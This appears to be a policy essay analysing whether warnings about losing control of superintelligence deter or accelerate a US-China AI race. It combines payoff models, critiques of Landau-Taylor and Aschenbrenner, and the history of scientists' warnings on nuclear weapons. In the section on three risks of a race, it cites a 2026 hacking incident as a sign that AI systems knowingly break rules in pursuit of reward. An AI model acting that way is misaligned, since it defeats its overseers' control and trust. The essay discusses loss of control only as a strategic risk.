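If one state races alone, control fails with probability p. That state gets 10 if control holds and −10 if it fails, an average of 10 − 20p. Its rival gets 0 if control holds and −10 if it fails, an average of −10p. If both states race, the probability that control fails rises to p + 0.1. Each state then has an even chance of getting 10 if control holds, which is worth 5, and gets −10 if it fails. The average for each is 3.5 − 15p.

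Against a rival that holds back, racing is better if 10 − 20p is greater than 5, which means that p is below 0.25. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 3.5 − 15p is greater than −10p, which means that p is below 0.70. So there are three ranges:

- **p below 0.25:** Racing is better whatever the rival does. Both states race, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
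- **p between 0.25 and 0.70:** Each state prefers to do what the other does. Mutual restraint is stable, and so is a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.
- **p above 0.70:** Holding back is better whatever the rival does, because joining the race would add more risk than the chance of winning is worth.

Leaders can't observe p, so they act on the value they believe. Suppose the true value is 0.4 but both governments believe it is 0.1. Both race, and each expects an average payoff of 2. The real average is −2.5, and each could have had 5 if both had held back. If researchers convinced both governments that the true value is 0.4, neither would have a reason to race against a rival that held back. This counts against the claim that warnings are futile, at least where leaders believe them.

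But belief alone would not stop the race. At p = 0.4, a state still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least one in three. At p = 0.3, that chance must be at least two in three. This is the situation James Miller described, in which rivals believe the warning and proceed at full speed anyway. Throughout the middle range, a warning needs to come with some assurance about what the other side is doing.

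A warning that convinces only one government may achieve nothing. If leaders in one capital believe that p is 0.4 and those in the other believe it is 0.1, the second state will race whatever the first does, and the first will then do better by racing too. It would hold back alone only if its leaders put p above 0.70. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which AGI is certain to arrive and two countries choose only whether to accelerate. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

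### If leaders fear defeat as much as extinction

Some leaders might think that a world run by their rival is no better than no world at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. (Their own proposal is for states to deter each other's projects by threatening sabotage.)

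In the illustrative game, this means changing the loser's payoff from 0 to −10. The lower threshold stays at 0.25, because a state does not risk defeat if its rival holds back. The upper threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.90, which is the highest possible value of p because p + 0.1 can't exceed 1. Holding back is therefore never the better choice against a rival that races, however high the danger. Mutual restraint remains stable above 0.25, but it needs more trust. At p = 0.4, a state now needs to think its rival is at least 62.5% likely to hold back before doing so itself, up from 33%.

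*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same result in a very similar game. The probability of losing control at which mutual restraint becomes stable depends on how bad leaders think loss of control would be compared with how good winning would be, not on how bad losing the race would be. If they think loss of control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% probability of it is enough to make restraint stable in that game. The worked game above assumes that the harm and the benefit are equally large, which favors the case for racing.

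A larger prize does move the lower threshold. If leaders value victory at 20 instead of 10, as an offensive realist might, racing alone is worthwhile up to p = 0.50, and the upper threshold becomes 0.80. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a leader might also value victory highly for a personal reason, since the rapid arrival of superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A warning could still deter such a leader, but it would have to be much more alarming.

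In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) fix the risk that a racing winner loses control at 15% and ask how bad that outcome must be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to benefit from pausing even while its rival races, loss of control must be about 8.9 times as bad. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both figures.

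Roussel and colleagues find that another outcome, which they call Subversion, is possible when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning without rushing, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win. A laggard therefore has to be more afraid of the danger than a leader before it will hold back. If the United States is as far ahead as its computing power suggests, American restraint would not be enough, and policymakers in Beijing might be harder to persuade than those in Washington.

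The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' interpretation of surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of such disasters at 10% or more. They also argue that governments have come to take the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked. For these reasons, their forecast is less useful than their thresholds.

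### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. For superintelligence to give the leader a decisive military advantage, the leader's capabilities would have to advance too fast for rivals to keep up, and the leader would have to be able to neutralise rivals' nuclear weapons.

One consequence is a greater risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project coming would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished. The project could avoid this if the rival didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then the rival wouldn't be racing and the project would have no purpose. Secrecy would also help, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. The rival might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would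 be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Spying could erase the project's lead, but a rival that couldn't steal the research would have more reason to attack.

Loss of control also becomes more dangerous under these assumptions. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The same sudden jump in capability that would make the advantage decisive would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

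Even a state that kept control of its AI would face a threat from within. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the country's other institutions as the country had over its rivals, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won a race run in democracy's name.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma and that verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation". In the illustrative game, this is correct for the middle range of p. But they write as if any non-negligible danger would put states in that range, and their own example shows otherwise. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. American leaders who put survival first and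 count a Chinese victory as equal to loss of control will build, because 10% is less than 20%. A warning could change that decision by raising the 10%, and an agreement could change it by lowering the 20%.

Katzke and Futerman can reach a higher total because a racing state must avoid war, loss of control and tyranny in turn. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 27%, just above the lower threshold in the illustrative game. This assumes that leaders fear all three. The officials who would control a superintelligence might not mind the concentration of power, because they would hold it. If they leave out tyranny, the total falls to 19%, and racing is again the better choice.

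Knowing that superintelligence would be powerful is different from knowing that it would be hard to control. Katzke and Futerman assume states that understand its strategic importance, but a government could accept every claim about military advantage and still believe its engineers when they say they can manage the system. The argument about loss of control works on such a government only if someone persuades it that the engineers may be wrong, as the alignment community is trying to do.

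### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues organise their case around the risks of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the technology. They take no position on whether superintelligence would give one country dominance, so they need fewer assumptions than Katzke and Futerman.

A country that starts a race risks losing it, because at most one side can win. For the United States this is probably the smallest of the three risks, given its lead in chips. But that lead doesn't protect a finished model from theft. According to *Against racing to AGI*, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

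Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack to stop a project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and China and the United States seem unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed opponent over research that appears harmless. Either might take that risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other country, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war less deliberately. It would speed up the automation of military decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis, and add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

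If disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, a successful warning could raise the risk of one. A government that learned that a rival's project might escape control and kill everyone would have a new reason to attack it. This is another reason to pair the warning with assurance.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst risk, and it is the one that distinguishes this race from earlier arms races. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though opinion is weak evidence about a system that nobody has built. They also cite the investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as a more concrete sign that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A race would make such problems harder to solve, since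 it would take time and staff away from safety research and make the two countries less willing to work on it together.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. If all four are true, refusing to race could let an authoritarian rival gain that advantage. Advocates of racing can add that aligned AGI might cure diseases and raise living standards, so delay could also harm people.

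They can also argue that developing AI faster need not make it less safe. Researchers may be unable to learn how to align very capable systems until they have such systems to study, and advanced AI could do much of the research. On this view, slowing AI development slows alignment work by about as much. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues separately that faster development of AGI could improve stability between rival powers.

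Leopold Aschenbrenner's version is the most persuasive to someone who already worries about loss of control. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, some country is going to lead, so it may as well be the one most likely to be careful. The Armstrong model supports the claim about using a lead for safety, since a leader with a wide margin can take every precaution.

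Rendall and colleagues reply that a leader with room to prioritize safety might not do so. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has said it will pursue global AI dominance, cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Consistent with this, Pete Hegseth's January memorandum ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then either to accept American terms or to be overthrown without unacceptable harm. Each of these could happen, but it seems unwise to count on all of them.

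The argument that safety research needs capable systems is partly right, but researchers also need time with those systems. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping when a model fails them. Some protection has to come from laws and international agreements, which faster computers don't speed up very much.

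Winning may also be worth less than advocates of racing think. A decisive advantage could require a lead of many generations of AI, and a rival could shrink that lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. *Against racing to AGI* sets out these points in a series of payoff tables. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. It then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the advantage is doubtful. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

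That is true only in the strict sense. In the revised table, a state does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. Given those payoffs, a cautious government would race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's other claims, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that cooperation would bring further benefits. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival will race regardless. In the illustrative game, that state should race too unless p is above 0.70.

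Much therefore depends on whether China is already committed to racing, and the public evidence suggests that it isn't. The advice to race is sound across most of the range of p only if China is committed, and advocates who treat that commitment as a fact could make it true by acting on it. The critics of racing are less independent of one another than they may appear, because the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the paper by Rendall and colleagues, and the model by Roussel and colleagues. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

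Besides trying to win the race or stop it, governments can make coming second less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, however fast the technology advances. In the illustrative game, raising the loser's payoff from 0 to 3 lowers the upper threshold from 0.70 to about 0.53, so a less alarming warning would be enough to keep a state out of a race that its rival had already joined.

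## Whether warnings speed up the development they oppose

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and once belonged to the movement he criticises, has made the fullest case that warnings backfire. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that the alignment community has already sped up AI development by inspiring companies to build it and is about to do so again by persuading governments.

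### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor argues that the alignment community spent two decades telling technologists that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and that some of them decided to build it. He names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2013, he recalls, he asked two of the movement's leaders why they expected publicity to help when it might inspire people to accelerate the research. He writes that both accepted this could happen, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is only his recollection of the conversation, but Brian Tomasik was considering the same risk that year.

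The second part is his prediction that if the community convinces the US government that AI is too important to leave to private companies, the government will "drive research and development for military purposes". He says it has done this with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years. The same researchers would probably continue the same work in military labs.

He then questions whether a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. In his view, Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If that decline continues, the government will be less able to handle AGI in 2032 than in 2027. Nobody knows when AGI will come or when institutions will recover, so an arbitrary delay could easily do harm. He thinks people should instead work on improving institutions, so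 that officials understand the fields they regulate, universities are free of fraud and engineers run technology companies. These changes would help if AGI came soon and would be worthwhile even if it never came.

Landau-Taylor sees no reason to think that superintelligence is near. His claims about warnings don't depend on this view, but his preferred alternative does, because reforming universities and government takes decades. His doubt looks less justified than it did in January 2025. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

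Some critics of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that they want time for technical research, which accumulates even while institutions decay. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on the essay agreed that the movement had sparked an arms race but still defended slowing down. The reader argued that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that a slower pace would leave more time to learn from them. These are good answers to the claim that delay is useless, but a badly run government might not apply what researchers learn.

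Landau-Taylor thinks the philosophical arguments about danger are strong enough to justify technical research. His essay is therefore a case against campaigning, and critics who cite it against safety research in general go further than he does.

### How the labs began

The alignment community helped to fund DeepMind, but the founders did not need its warnings to give them the idea. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays started much of the movement, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the cause, also invested early. But one of the founders, Shane Legg, had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before the company started.

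The case is stronger for OpenAI. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. That sequence doesn't prove causation, but Sam Altman's own words support Landau-Taylor. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. He may have been needling a critic. His May 2015 email to Musk, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public, is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. Altman took the danger seriously but decided to compete because, as he told Musk, it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

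Anthropic's founders were already building large models at OpenAI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they left because the company's pace of progress alarmed them. Concern about safety therefore explains Anthropic's founding better than that of the other two labs. Anthropic's effect on the overall pace of development is harder to judge, because its founders moved their skills from one lab to another but also created a new competitor.

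Much of Landau-Taylor's evidence is about how the community used its money and contacts. The foundation Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and starting in 2015, leaders of the effective altruism movement invited AI labs to recruit at their conferences. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was one of the movement's largest donors, invested $500 million in Anthropic. People can warn about a technology without financing it or supplying its staff, so this evidence counts against the funding and recruiting more than against the warnings.

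### What would have happened without the warnings

Much of the underlying technology came from people with other motives. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, Sutskever helped build the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Someone would very probably have combined these ideas with large amounts of computing power even if Yudkowsky had never written about AI.

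Investors also had their own reasons to fund AGI development. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) attributes the rise of AGI to venture capital, which profits from grand promises that nobody can check for years. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and by April 2025 OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion in a single round. Investors on that scale could look at a product with paying customers. However, the paper treats talk of catastrophe as part of the same hype, because predictions of abundance and of extinction both make AGI seem inevitable and urgent. This partly supports Landau-Taylor. The paper is a theoretical study of public statements, so it can show that fear and promise occur together but not how much money either raised.

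Without the warnings, Google might have kept its lead longer. It had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 but had withheld them from the public. So the warnings probably brought the AI boom forward, perhaps by months if another company was about to do what OpenAI did, or by years if none was. They may also have changed who led the boom. A lab whose founders worry about alignment is more likely to employ people to work on it, although Landau-Taylor expects such people to offer little more than platitudes about safety.

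### From the labs to the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligent systems at OpenAI, best fits Landau-Taylor's prediction. *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The government wouldn't have to own the labs. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

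He argues that private labs can't be left to manage alone because their security is too weak to keep out Chinese spies and no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He also thinks competing startups might rush through an intelligence explosion without solving alignment, and that regulation would be too slow to stop them. He therefore counts the risk of losing control, which other researchers cite as a reason to halt development, among his reasons for a state project.

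But Aschenbrenner expects frightening events, rather than essays, to prompt officials to start the project. Officials might see an AI system help novices make biological weapons, or discover Chinese spies inside the labs. He compares this to the covid pandemic, which American leaders dismissed until March 2020, before spending trillions on their response within weeks. He also cites the slow official response to Leo Szilárd's early alarm about the atomic bomb. If he is right, a government project would come even without warnings from researchers, and a warning could only make it start sooner and leave the government better prepared. He wants that because he thinks a late, hurried project would be worse.

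His motives are hard to separate. The essays combine concern about alignment with a belief that "the free world's very survival" is at stake. According to Transformer, he launched an investment fund shortly afterwards that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* thought that his work had made the idea of a nationalised project more respectable, but that military involvement was inevitable anyway.

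In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, listing this first among its recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations with China. The policy analyst Dean Ball describes it as well respected in Washington in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

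The commission's recommendations came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, so he may have influenced them, but their content suggests that rivalry mattered more. They do not mention AI safety or alignment, although they ask for a review of safety testing on consumer products from China. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to militaries. If any warning from the alignment community reached the commissioners, they adopted its claims about the power AI could bring but not its concerns about controlling AI.

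American officials had heard AI compared with the Manhattan Project before Aschenbrenner made the comparison. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI in 2017 by warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The Biden and Trump administrations also showed the opposite of the pattern Landau-Taylor's account predicts, though they differed in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Senior officials under President Biden came to take AGI seriously, and Transformer traces part of their thinking to research organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Their main response was to restrict China's access to advanced chips,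 which was hostile and may have made a race more likely, but was not a military programme to build AGI. Under President Trump, several important officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it "a distraction". Yet this administration removed rules on AI, sped up the construction of data centres and pushed the Pentagon to buy more AI.

### Who promotes the story of a race

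Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has studied the rhetoric of an AI race for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which he wrote with Cave, distinguishes the story of a race from an actual race and examines the dangers of each, including less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. In later work, he looks at who spreads the story and why. He co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, which starts with China's 2017 announcement that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

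American companies soon used the announcement to argue against regulation and for military spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the reasoning behind such campaigns a "Regulation Sacrifice". On this reasoning, a state should drop any rule that slows its own companies if beating the rival matters more than anything else.

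None of these campaigns relied on the idea that humans might lose control of AI, and several began before most officials had thought about AGI. This is good evidence for one reply to Landau-Taylor, that the US government was already accelerating AI and would have continued without the alignment community.

Warnings could still have sped up development indirectly, through the labs they helped to create. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every policy proposal. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. If fear of AI led people to found these companies, that fear is partly responsible for what they now tell the government about China.

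Showing who benefits from a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke therefore also examine whether China is racing to build AGI. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and conclude that the race is between American companies. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and in its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 China promises to explore ways to develop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race as a "dangerous fiction" fits the Chinese state better than those companies.

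The story can also become true by weakening the people in China who want restraint. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening, which declares a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

### Two messages in one warning

A warning that AI is powerful should affect a government differently from a warning that nobody can yet control it. In the illustrative game between two states, the first raises the value of winning and the second raises p, the probability that control fails. Suppose a government values victory at 5, the same as mutual restraint, so it has nothing to gain by racing against a rival that holds back. If a warning then convinces it that victory is worth 20 and that p is 0.4, racing alone would give it an average of 8. That is more than the 5 from mutual restraint, so the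 warning has created a reason to race. If the warning had conveyed only the danger, racing alone would have given it an average of −1.

A warning about losing control of AI also implies that AI will be powerful, because losing control of a weak system wouldn't be a catastrophe. But the effect of a warning depends on what the listener already believes. In 2013 hardly anyone in government thought AGI was possible, so a warning could have done a lot to spread the idea. By 2026 companies with products to sell were constantly telling officials how powerful AI was. A warning now does little to strengthen that belief but may do a lot to convince officials that people could lose control of AI, so Landau-Taylor's argument is more convincing about the past than about the present.

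One reply to his essay proposed that advocates use the US government's competitive instinct instead of opposing it, by arguing that whoever solves alignment first wins and that a misaligned AI is itself one of the hostile powers in the race. Military projects might then work on control. Another commenter estimated that about $0.1 billion is spent on AI safety and about $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that cared about both could increase safety spending many times over, but not capabilities spending. These figures are rough, but the difference is so large that the point would hold even if they were far off.

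A serious weakness of the proposal is that a government can see whether its AI wins at cyber operations far more easily than whether it is aligned. Officials under pressure could declare alignment solved too early and go ahead. Each side would also have a reason to keep its findings secret, although both would be safer if the other used them. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem, since it counts on a government to use its lead to work on safety when nobody can say how much safety is enough.

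### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Dated internal documents would be the most useful evidence of what drove a decision. If warnings did, officials should have been citing the risk of losing control before they made the decision. If companies did, the decision should follow their lobbying and give them what they asked for. If rivalry did, the decision should follow events in China. Public explanations are less reliable. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that the president had been right, although a model released that same day is unlikely to have been the reason for the decision.

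Britain would make a useful comparison with the United States. Landau-Taylor writes that members of the community hold key positions in both governments, but Britain is not competing with China for first place. If persuading officials is enough to produce a military AGI programme, Britain should start one too. If only the United States does, its rivalry with China or its much larger AI industry is a better explanation.

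Researchers could test the two messages by briefing one group of officials or legislative staff on how powerful AI may become and another on why nobody can yet control it, then asking each group to divide a budget between military development, safety research and negotiations. If the briefing about control raised the share given to military development as much as the briefing about power did, Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments would be much harder to dismiss.

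## What scientists' warnings did to earlier weapons

Nobody has tried such an experiment with AI, but scientists have been warning governments about new weapons since 1939, and declassified records show who received the warnings and what they decided. These cases can test premise 4, the claim that warnings either have no effect on states or spur them on. There are few such cases, and historians remember them partly because they were dramatic, so they can disprove some sweeping claims but can't show how likely the next warning is to work.

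### The letter of 1939

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilárd, wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He believed that Germany was supporting this research and urged the United States to do the same. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter in October, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official US history. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium, which met within ten days. The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000.

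Einstein and Szilárd wanted their 1939 letter to President Roosevelt to lead to an American nuclear programme, and eventually it did. The letter looks like the clearest case of a warning that started an arms programme, but it gives little evidence about whether warnings backfire, because they weren't asking for restraint. It does count against the claim that states ignore scientists, since two refugees with one well-placed friend got the president to act.

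Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" it was vital. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 his uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. Britain's MAUD Committee changed American minds that summer. According to Gosling, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, and by the following spring the project had plenty of money and a clear goal.

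The dates support Wellerstein. For almost two years after the letter, the government funded only small studies, and it committed to building a bomb only once it had estimated the material and time required. If AI is similar, a working product or a credible engineering plan will speed up a state programme more than an essay about superintelligence will, and companies produce far more of these products and plans than the alignment community does.

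The fear behind the letter also turned out to be mistaken. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. The false belief about Germany's progress did more to start this race than any belief about the weapon's dangers.

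### Inside the Manhattan Project

The people who first advised against a nuclear arms race had the best access to political leaders, but they did not change policy. In September 1944 Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, urging international control. They hoped that the prospect of a hydrogen bomb, far more powerful than an atomic one, would persuade him and Roosevelt. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) records that their advice failed, as did similar advice from the physicist Niels Bohr. Roosevelt and Stimson kept the bomb secret to use it in later diplomacy.

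Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had less access and started later. On 1 June 1945 a committee advising Stimson recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist James Franck and his colleagues formed their group only after hearing of this recommendation.

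Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries doubt any American offer to give up the weapon. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949. They also argued that if international control was hopeless and a race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because rivals would start slowly while they were unsure whether it worked.

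The report addressed officials who cared mainly about national advantage, and its forecast was good, but it had no visible effect. Four eminent physicists on the government's Scientific Panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered a demonstration of the bomb. In the panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could now cite scientists who were better known than the ones opposing it.

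After James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, refused to pass on a memorandum from him, Szilárd tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, which led to him. According to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves later looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilárd.

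Truman never read the petition, so it isn't evidence that he would have ignored the scientists. Its failure to reach him shows that a secret state project can stop a warning without anyone having to answer it. The petition also didn't represent the views of most of the project's staff. Galison and Bernstein note that few scientists on the project opposed using the bomb on Japan.

### The hydrogen bomb

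The 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb is a better test, because the scientists were official advisers and gave their advice before the government had committed itself. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. It had almost always followed the committee's technical advice.

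The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member supported such an effort. The bomb's explosive power would be limited only by what a vehicle could carry, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. The members still supported other nuclear weapons. In the same report, they recommended intensified work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and said they were not satisfied with the current scale of production of bomb material.

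The members disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build one, arguing that its stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join the promise. They thought that even without inspectors, existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

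The commission itself split three to two against the weapon. Truman appointed a committee of three senior officials, met them on 31 January 1950 and approved the work after seven minutes. He reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. This account comes from a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser.

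Truman reasoned as a state in the illustrative game does when it expects its rival to race. The committee's majority had no good answer to him because they gave no solid reason why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. Fermi and Rabi did have an answer, because a state can safely hold back if it will find out in time that its rival has not. Bundy found no evidence that anyone put their idea to Truman. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that his advisers failed him by leaving out a third, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

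Bundy gave several reasons for the omission. Secrecy limited the debate to a handful of people, and even the State Department's chief planner, George Kennan, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. Supporters of the weapon lobbied Congress and the Pentagon while the committee kept quiet, which Rabi later regretted. Oppenheimer may have come to dislike his opponents so much that he stopped looking for a compromise. Few officials in 1949 trusted the Soviet Union enough to propose one.

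The physicists had also been inconsistent, which gave officials some reason to doubt that their latest advice would last. Galison and Bernstein show that Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. By then Ernest Lawrence, who had opposed the weapon in 1945, was campaigning for it.

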